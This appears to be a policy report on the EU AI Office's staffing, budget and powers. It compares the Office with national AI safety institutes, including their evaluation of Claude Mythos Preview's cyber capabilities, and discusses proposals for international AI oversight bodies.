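### The 2027 budget and the next seven years

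Even the 40 advertised jobs are not certain, because the Commission reserves the right in the call to "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment" depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. It presented its draft 2027 budget in June 2026, and Parliament and the Council must adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*.

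The Office needs very little of the EU budget. The Council of the European Union's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) contains €192.9 billion in spending commitments. The Omnibus tasks would cost €7.7 million in 2027, or about €1 in every €25,000. The difficulty is that the Office needs specialists who can plan several years ahead, while the Commission can confirm the Office's posts only after a yearly negotiation over the entire EU budget.

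The Digital Europe Programme ends in 2027, so the Office will also need new funding for many of its contract agents. The Commission's proposal for 2028 to 2034 includes 2,500 additional staff for EU institutions, and cites shortages in IT security and AI (heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*). These posts are for many EU bodies, so the Office would have to compete for its share.

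If the Commission fills all 40 jobs and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 staff by the end of 2027, just over half the number Voss wanted for 2025. Most high-risk rules also start to apply in December 2027, which will give the same units more systems to check.

### Would an agency have found it easier to hire?

An agency would have had a clear advantage in retaining staff. According to the Commission's 2026 vacancy notice, agencies can offer some contract agents permanent contracts, whereas the AI Office can keep them for six years at most. The notice also lists "offices" as an exception to this limit, but the exception does not seem to cover the AI Office, which is part of a Commission department.

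Independence alone does not remove the limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor is independent of the Commission, yet it advertised for AI specialists on the same six-year terms in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024). To offer better conditions, it would have had to create permanent posts or use a different type of contract.

The EU's pay scales and citizenship rule would also have applied to a separate AI agency. In its plans for AMLA, the Commission used the same categories of employee as in its own departments, and budgeted only half a year's salary for most recruits in their first year because hiring them would take time. An AI agency would have faced the same delays.

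An agency would have had more control over its money if legislators had let it charge fees, as AMLA can. But the Commission can also collect fees under the DSA, so legislators could give the Office a steadier income without turning it into an agency. Parliament and the Council could also approve more posts for temporary agents in the annual budget. Temporary agents cost more than contract agents, but these posts would suit specialists whom the Office wants to keep throughout a long investigation.

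## How does the AI Office compare with AI safety institutes elsewhere?

The AI Office serves as the EU's AI safety institute, though no law gives it that title. Its counterparts in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and South Korea test models or study their risks but cannot punish companies. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses.

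### The AI Office as the EU's safety institute

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies three features that the British, American and Japanese institutes initially shared. They were government bodies with technical staff, focused on the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. The AI Office is a regulator with a much broader mandate, so the paper treats it as a separate development of the same period.

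The paper still includes the Office in its survey because it does much of the same work as the safety institutes. The Office has a unit for AI safety, treats evaluating general-purpose models as a core activity, holds technical talks with other institutes and represents the EU at their meetings. According to the OECD, the Office also conducts and commissions research on systemic risks. In August 2025 its director, Lucilla Sioli, said at an event held by the US think tank CSIS that the Office took part in joint tests with other institutes, for example to see how models behave in different languages. She added that the participants had "very different profiles".

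So far the Office has worked more on rules than on testing models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares its functions with those of the UK institute. Both develop methods for evaluating models and watch for unforeseen risks, but only the Office helps apply a law and investigates breaches of it. By March 2025 the UK institute had evaluated 16 models. The Office had evaluated none, but it had organised the drafting of the code of practice for model providers, with more than 1,000 participants.

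The Commission has since begun to buy in expertise, with a €9 million tender for outside organisations to evaluate models (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). But by early December 2026 the Office had not yet carried out a formal evaluation under the AI Act.

### The UK institute

The British government created the AI Security Institute without legislation in November 2023, from a taskforce on advanced models it had set up that April. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Legally, it is no more separate from ministers than the AI Office is from the Commission.

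According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding. That sum dates from the taskforce, and the budget has grown since. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies that the UK institute receives roughly $80 million a year.

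The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but warn that its access to unreleased models is under threat because that access depends on the companies' goodwill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law that would make the testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, but two years later the agreements were still voluntary.

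Pressure for such a law has grown. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" while more people call for regulation. On 12 October 2026 the government announced a package of measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the package includes changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The package does not seem to have changed the institute's position, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described its access as voluntary five weeks later.

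The institute's staff have unusually direct access to the head of government. Farrell counts this as one of its main strengths and contrasts it with the AI Office, whose experts work several levels below the commissioners. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

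### The US centre after the White House accord

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

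CAISSI rests on executive decisions, but in June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

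ABC News reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

In October a plan emerged to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president.

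The administration has also given some of the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a classified assessment of models' cyberattack capabilities, in which developers take part voluntarily. If a model exceeds a secret threshold, the government asks for access up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

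On 29 September six large AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027.

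The accord therefore gives private auditors much of the work that a public institute might have done. An auditor paid by the company can examine its records in detail, but the public has no guarantee of seeing the results. CAISSI could have provided an independent check, but it has little money and no longer publishes its findings.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 by government decision. Araujo and colleagues place it under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, and its staff work at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. The institute evaluates models but also spends much of its time on guidance, such as comparing Japan's AI guidelines for businesses with NIST's framework for managing AI risks to show companies where the two overlap. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and contains no penalties.

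South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and planned to employ about 30 people there. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to operate such an institute, so it has a statutory basis that the British and American institutes lack.

The same South Korean law requires developers of the most computationally demanding AI systems to assess and reduce risks. The science ministry enforces this duty and can order corrections, while the institute provides research and technical advice. The ministry's power is modest, since the maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000) and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Still, South Korea is the closest example of the arrangement the EU could have chosen, with a binding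 law and an institute that does not enforce it.

| Body | Founding act | Host | Staff | Budget | Access to models | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024, then the AI Act | European Commission | More than 140, about half of them in enforcement | €46.5 million at the start, for the whole Office | Voluntary at first, compulsory since August 2026 | Has demanded information, no formal evaluation yet |
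| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, November 2023 | Science ministry | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year | Voluntary | Tests frontier models and publishes results |
| US CAISSI | Executive decision, November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | About a dozen in 2024, with departures since | $10 million a year | Voluntary | No permanent director, has stopped publishing |
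| Japan AI Safety Institute | Government decision, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | A few dozen | Unclear in 2024 | Voluntary | Works on evaluations and guidance |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Government decision, November 2024, with a basis in statute since January 2026 | State-funded electronics laboratory | About 30 planned at launch | Public research funding | Voluntary, though the ministry can investigate | Advises while the ministry enforces |

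The budgets are hard to compare because the AI Office also funds innovation work and, unlike the safety institutes, has to prepare cases for court. But the UK institute clearly has more people who can test a frontier model than any of the other institutes or the AI Office, whose safety unit has about 40 staff.

### How the UK and the EU responded to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too good at finding security weaknesses for a public release, so it gave access only to selected companies and organisations. The UK institute also got access and published its results on 13 April. Two days later the British government wrote to business leaders with advice on protecting their systems.

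The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute used. In the first, a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

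The simulation was easier than a real attack because no one was defending the network and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore did not conclude that the model could break into well-defended systems. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. A newer version later completed all the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

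European authorities had much less access to the model. The Decoder reports that when POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in April, only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic, and it could not test the model. Anthropic later briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, but a briefing does not let officials check what the company tells them.

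The EU had a legal basis for asking questions. The AI Act's duties for providers already applied, and its preamble names offensive cyber capabilities as a source of systemic risk. Farrell argues that the Act covers a model from the earliest stage of training if the provider plans to sell it in the EU. But Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. In any case, the Commission could not compel an answer until 2 August.

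The episode therefore compares an experienced tester with a regulator whose main powers had not yet taken effect. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and was in regular contact with the AI Office, so the episode does not show that it preferred the UK institute because the institute couldn't fine it. The Decoder blames the EU's lack of a technical counterpart at the same level, and the institute's own account supports this explanation. The institute had tracked models' cyber skills since 2023 and had the simulations ready when Mythos arrived.

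The UK's response was also limited, because the institute could measure the danger and the government could warn businesses, but neither could have stopped a general release, which Anthropic had already decided against. A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Farrell describes as similarly capable. OpenAI planned to release it less restrictively, and British testers had no legal way to change that plan.

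### The case for joining testing and enforcement

Compulsory access is the clearest advantage of a combined body. A company that volunteers access to its model sets the terms, whereas the Commission can ask for access that includes the model's weights. The Commission may not need to use this power often, because a company that knows it can be forced to give access has more reason to agree early.

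But the formal steps before an evaluation take time, and the Office would struggle to match the UK institute's six days if it followed them. It will still need voluntary cooperation when a dangerous model appears suddenly or when a provider keeps one off the EU market.

A combined body can also act on what it finds. Suppose testers discover that a model can take over the controls of a water plant. The UK institute can tell the developer, warn water companies and brief ministers. The AI Office can do the same and then prepare an order requiring the provider to reduce the risk. Its testers can also record their work in a form that courts will accept, which an outside research team may not think to do.

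American road safety works in a similar way. According to ABC News, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, so the people who write the rules know from their own tests how cars behave in a collision. But crash tests are much more settled than tests of AI models. A car that passes this year will behave the same way next year, whereas a model may do better if testers let it work for longer. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of the computing budget the institute gave it.

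Farrell proposes joining testing and enforcement even more closely by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to get authorisation before they put a model on the EU market, as makers of medicines must. The AI Office, or testers working for it, would have to examine every such model before its release. This would close the gap that Mythos exposed, but only for models that companies want to sell in Europe, and it would require far more testers than the Office has.

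### The case for keeping them apart

Companies may be more open with a body that cannot fine them. An engineer who suspects a flaw in a safety filter can discuss it with researchers at an institute, but the company's lawyers may object to sharing the same information with a body that could use it as evidence. Thurnherr and colleagues recognise this difficulty and recommend that the UK institute and the AI Office work together on standards but evaluate models separately when this requires sensitive information or special access.

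In *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, Ilves calls Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos out of Europe a "rational calculation within the architecture Europe built". Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish cybersecurity company, also argues that Europe lacks capabilities of its own. If that lack is the main problem, giving the testers a separate institution would not solve it.

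A 2010 EU regulation requires member states to keep air accident investigators functionally independent of the aviation authorities, and the investigators may not apportion blame. This lets pilots describe their mistakes more freely, and other airlines can learn from them. It would be a good model for investigating incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, where the EU needs a full account quickly. It suits routine supervision less well, because someone still has to check whether companies comply with the law.

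The limited evidence on AI companies is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed the code of practice and held regular talks with the AI Office before it had the power to fine them. But by October 2026 the Office had found the documents they volunteered about their security incidents insufficient, so a separate institute that relied on voluntary disclosure might not have learned much more.

Scientific independence is another reason to separate testing from enforcement. A tester who works for an enforcer may feel pressure to support a case that colleagues have already opened, or to play down a risk if superiors want to avoid a dispute. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related objection to the American cyber assessment, that no outsider can catch an error if one official both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation proposes that federally funded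 research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision.

Part of the same criticism applies to the AI Office. It organised the drafting of the code of practice, monitors whether providers follow it, and will evaluate their models and help prepare decisions on fines. The EU has more safeguards than the American cyber assessment, including the scientific panel and court review, but they mostly help when the Office acts. If the Office quietly decided that a model was safe enough, the provider would have no reason to complain and the public might never see the test.

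CAISSI's recent history is the best evidence that separating scientists from enforcement does not by itself protect them. It has no power to fine anyone, yet it stopped publishing and its staff came under closer political control. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their next models also has a reason not to embarrass them, and Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. A legal right to publish would probably do more for independence than organizational separation.

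Hiring speed is a weaker argument for separating testers from enforcers than it first appears. Farrell explains that the UK institute can pay technical experts about twice a normal civil service salary because the government counts the cost as research and development. The institute also shortened recruitment by getting approval for whole categories of jobs at once. Both are administrative changes inside an ordinary ministry. The Commission could look for similar ones while keeping its testers and enforcers together, although the EU's common staff rules would limit how much it could raise pay.

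AI oversight bodies need to move quickly because their tests soon become outdated. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace. If a team takes most of a year to hire an engineer, its tests may be obsolete by the time the engineer starts.

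### Would a second European institute help?

Proposals for a new European AI institution differ in purpose. The decentralised agency that Novelli and colleagues suggest would take over the AI Office's regulatory work, so a single body would still both test models and enforce the rules. In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE in November 2025. RAISE pools computing power, data and funding for researchers. It could improve the science of evaluation, but it is not meant to test commercial models for a regulator.

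Some member states have built their own bodies. In early 2025, France launched INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together existing public organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. A European institute could similarly be an alliance of national laboratories that share tests and computers. Spain instead created AESIA, an agency that supervises AI companies.

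Farrell's reply to such ideas is, in effect, to fix the AI Office first. He wants permanent contracts for its technology specialists, a direct line from them to von der Leyen's cabinet, and rapid-response procedures like those under the Digital Services Act. These changes would be faster than founding an institute. A second body would also split the few people in Europe who can evaluate a frontier model between two employers, which is probably the most serious practical objection to creating one.

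A separate institute would also need access to models. If that access were voluntary, it would start where the UK institute was in 2023, without the relationships the UK institute has built since. If the Commission obtained access on its behalf, companies would treat the institute as part of the regulator and be much less open with it than hoped. Legislators could try to prevent this by forbidding the institute to pass on what companies tell it in confidence, but the institute would then have to keep quiet about some breaches of the law.

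A compromise would be to move the testers into the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It already houses the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose specialists help enforce the Digital Services Act from outside the department that runs the cases. The testers would have their own managers and could publish their methods, while the AI Office would decide what to do with the results. They would still work for the Commission, so the move would protect them more from pressure by the enforcement team than by the commissioners.

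### Why did the EU combine the two tasks?

The EU gave the AI Office both testing and enforcement, but the founding documents do not argue for combining them. The Commission's decision of January 2024 only lists both among the Office's tasks. Neither the Spanish presidency's notes of autumn 2023 nor von der Leyen's speech at the Bletchley summit explains why one body should do both.

The EU probably combined testing and enforcement in one office because negotiators saw testing as part of enforcement. Their draft of November 2023 allowed the enforcer to evaluate a model to check whether its provider complied with the law, much as a market surveillance authority can send a toy to a laboratory. The timing supports this inference. The presidency first sketched the Office on 17 October 2023, about two weeks before the UK and the United States announced their institutes, so there was hardly an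 established alternative to copy. The shortage of specialists may also have played a role, but no document from the negotiations gives it as a reason.

The British, American and Japanese governments had no comparable law to enforce. A minister can set up a research team within weeks, but only a legislature can oblige companies to hand over their models. The institutes in those three countries may therefore lack regulatory powers as much because there was no legislation as because of any belief that testers and enforcers should be separate. South Korea's legislature could have combined the two roles, but it gave enforcement to the ministry and research to the institute.

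## Could a body with members beyond the EU oversee AI?

An international body could test AI models, compare results and warn governments, but governments would find it much harder to let it give orders to companies. They have already agreed on three bodies for related work: a network of AI safety institutes, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and a conference of governments under a Council of Europe treaty. None of them can give orders to companies. In September 2026 Finland and Norway called for a new international institution, and Canada proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI.

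### The network of AI safety institutes

The AI Office and its counterparts launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. Araujo and colleagues mention a Chinese AI Safety Network, but in 2024 it had few links to the government, so it was not an obvious counterpart.

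Each government pays for its own institute, and the network has no treaty or inspectors. Members develop tests together and run some jointly, which helps show whether a result depends on the model or on how one team tested it. But the network cannot make a company supply a model. An institute that gets early access under an agreement with the developer can share its methods with the other members, but not necessarily the model or the sensitive results.

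Some governments want the network to do more. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. They expect the network to help make methods and results comparable and accessible to more countries.

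A government without its own testers could then check whether two institutes had reached the same conclusion about a model. But the signatories decide for themselves which findings are sensitive, and the most worrying results are the most likely to stay secret. Google and Meta were not on the initial list of companies. The companies also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, a promise that has little effect in a country without such standards.

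### The UN's scientific panel

In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, all 193 UN member states committed to more cooperation on AI. The General Assembly established two bodies in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it.

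The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report once a year without prescribing policies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the panel because no country has a veto in the Assembly. However, the Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind member states, so it could not give the panel power over companies.

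The EU's scientific panel has a narrower job than the UN panel but more influence over a regulator, because the AI Office must decide whether to act on its alerts. No authority would have to respond if the UN panel warned about a model. The UN panel's advantage is its membership, since a government that distrusts the EU or the United States may still accept a finding from scientists appointed by the whole General Assembly.

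Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks is "already in our hands". On that view, governments need to carry out what they have discussed before they design another institution.

### The Conference of the Parties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign, but signing alone did not make them parties. The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

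The parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They meet in the Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the convention, consider amendments, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining. The Council of Europe provides the secretariat, and parties from outside the organisation contribute to the cost.

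Of the three arrangements, only the convention imposes legal duties, but they fall on states, and the Conference cannot fine a state that ignores them. Each party may apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take other measures to address the risks. The convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. The Conference could ask a government how it protects people from biased decisions by public authorities, but it would struggle to find out whether an unreleased model can break into a power company's network.

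### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling foreign colleagues about AI in September 2026, after warnings from people who develop it. He told the news agency NTB that his government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (NTB, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). On 21 September, he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal.

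*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories at launch: leaders from 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

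The call leaves open the main choice, which is how the institution would enable verification. It could send its own inspectors into AI companies, or only publish tests for national institutes to run themselves. Sending inspectors would need a treaty and a large technical staff, while publishing tests would be close to what the network of institutes already does. The call also does not specify who would pay or how members would vote.

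An international institution could define the thresholds by the computation used in training, as the AI Act does, or by a test, such as whether a model can take over a simulated company network without help. If it used a test, it would need someone to run it on every new frontier model, and states would have to agree in advance on what to do when a model passed. Without that agreement, the institution would convene a meeting with no decision to take. Many governments could still learn about a danger at once at such a meeting, whereas Anthropic largely chose whom to brief when it announced Mythos.

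The signatories include eight EU countries and others as varied as Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, France, Japan and the United Kingdom did not sign at launch, so most of the companies the institution would need to monitor are based in countries that had not endorsed it. Britain has since worked bilaterally. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 12 November, covers AI security and international governance.

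### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's proposal is modeled on financial regulation. Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former central banker, chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. Shortly before the 2026 G7 summit, an American export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models. Carney compared dependence on a few powerful models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. In September he said that a global body for "technology stability" like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

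The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 and a few other financial centres. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel hosts the board and provides most of its funding. The board's decisions have no legal force. Members agree on standards, promise to write them into their own laws and then review each other's progress. For example, the board publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national authorities make those banks hold more capital.

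Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the plan with G20 countries on 18 September and with the G7 four days later. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), the new board would evaluate AI models before their release. That goes well beyond the role of its counterpart in finance, the Financial Stability Board, which reviews what governments do and leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. A board that tested models itself would need engineers, computers, secure premises and access to unreleased products, so it would resemble an international version of the UK's AI Security Institute.

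Canada could stay closer to Carney's comparison by leaving the tests to national institutes and having the board compare their results. That would be cheaper and much quicker to arrange, but the countries with the best testers would largely determine what the board knew. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

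| Body | Members | What it may do | Who pays | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten at launch, including the EU and the United States | Develop and compare tests | Each government pays for its own institute | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Assess evidence and report yearly | UN and voluntary contributions | No |
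| Conference of the Parties | Governments and the EU, once they ratify the convention | Review reports and make recommendations | Council of Europe, with contributions from other parties | No, although the convention binds its parties |
| Institution in the Finnish and Norwegian call | Open, addressed to all UN members | Set standards, enable verification and convene states | Not settled | Not settled |
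| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Not settled, discussed with the G7 and G20 | Evaluate models before release | Not settled | No, if it follows the financial model |

### Why is a treaty body harder to give powers?

The EU treaties require members to obey EU laws even if they voted against them, so a government that opposed the AI Act would still have to apply it. A new treaty with countries outside the EU would bind only those that ratified it, and most treaties let countries leave. Countries that host the largest AI companies have the most to lose from strict rules, so they have the strongest reason to stay out or demand weaker ones.

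The Commission can rely on courts as well. The Court of Justice reviews its fines, and national authorities help collect them. An international AI body would need every member to pass a law giving its decisions the same effect. Without a shared court, judges in different countries might also disagree about whether the body had exceeded its powers.

EU law is another obstacle. The Court of Justice might object to a treaty that let an outside body overrule the Commission on the AI Act. The Court guards its role as the final interpreter of EU law, and in 2014 it rejected the terms on which the EU was to join the European Convention on Human Rights. Confidentiality is a more practical problem. The Act lets the Commission share companies' secrets with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality agreement, but it does not mention international bodies, so the AI Office might need a change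 in the law before it could pass on what OpenAI or Anthropic had told it.

Funding is another weakness of an international body. EU member states must pay into the budget that funds the AI Office, but international bodies often depend on contributions that a government can delay when it dislikes a report. A few large contributors could put pressure on such a body's scientists without giving them instructions.

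The International Atomic Energy Agency is a treaty body whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, take samples and check records in states that have consented. If they find a breach, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the underlying treaty a few weeks later. Enforcement would be harder for an AI agency on this model, because most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which both have a veto.

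The United States currently opposes the idea. The day after the Finnish and Norwegian call, it was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). President Trump's September accord with AI companies relies mainly on self-regulation. Other countries can still set conditions for selling a model in their markets, as the EU does. But a company can respond by withholding the model, and the US government can also cut off access, as the export ban that Carney criticised shows.

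### The EU's diplomatic position

The Commission wants global rules for AI and has been waiting for US politics to become more favourable. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voter surveys suggested that concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the result. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, although it would take time.

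The congressional elections may help less than EU officials hope. Congress can pass laws on AI and give American testers more money, but the president conducts foreign policy and can veto bills. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. A modest board that requires no treaty seems more likely before the next presidential election than an agency with inspectors.

The EU has not united behind one body. Von der Leyen signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, but 19 of the 27 member states had not signed at launch. The Commission is pursuing the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. This means it doesn't have to commit to one forum, but each forum has different members, and a country that dislikes one proposal can say it prefers to wait for another.

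At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged member states to agree by the following year on a multilateral framework with independent, credible oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). That timetable is realistic only for a body with few powers. The EU took almost three years to agree on its anti-money-laundering authority, even though its members share a court and include no hostile superpower.

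### Is monitoring worth having without enforcement?

Supporters can argue that such a body would give governments information they can already use, and that it would not have to punish anyone itself because some of its members could. Suppose its experts found that a forthcoming model could attack hospital networks. The AI Office could open an evaluation and, if necessary, restrict the model in the EU. South Korea's science ministry could order corrections under its own law, and a country without an AI law could at least tell its hospitals to update their software.

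Countries could also join without first agreeing on a law, and companies might speak more openly to a body that cannot fine them. Such a body would matter most to countries that have no testers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy experts who met in Ottawa wanted "middle powers", possibly led by Canada, to shape the rules together. A group of such countries could pay for a testing team that few of them could afford alone, and a developer would have more reason to answer the group than to answer any one member.

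One objection to such a body is that it would probably learn less from developers than the AI Office does if it couldn't fine them. The AI Office was not satisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their security incidents, even though it can fine them. The new body might test only the models that developers were willing to submit, and a developer could then advertise a good result. Governments might also use the body as an excuse to postpone their own laws.

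Like a second European institute, a new body would compete for the same few specialists. And if it could publish only what all its members accepted, a member country could block a finding about one of its own companies. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

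The argument for a monitoring body is stronger if the body supplements enforceable laws than if it replaces them. With the EU as a member, it would include at least one regulator that can demand access to a model and act on a warning. But for models that companies keep off the European market, the body would depend on the developer's goodwill or on help from the American government.
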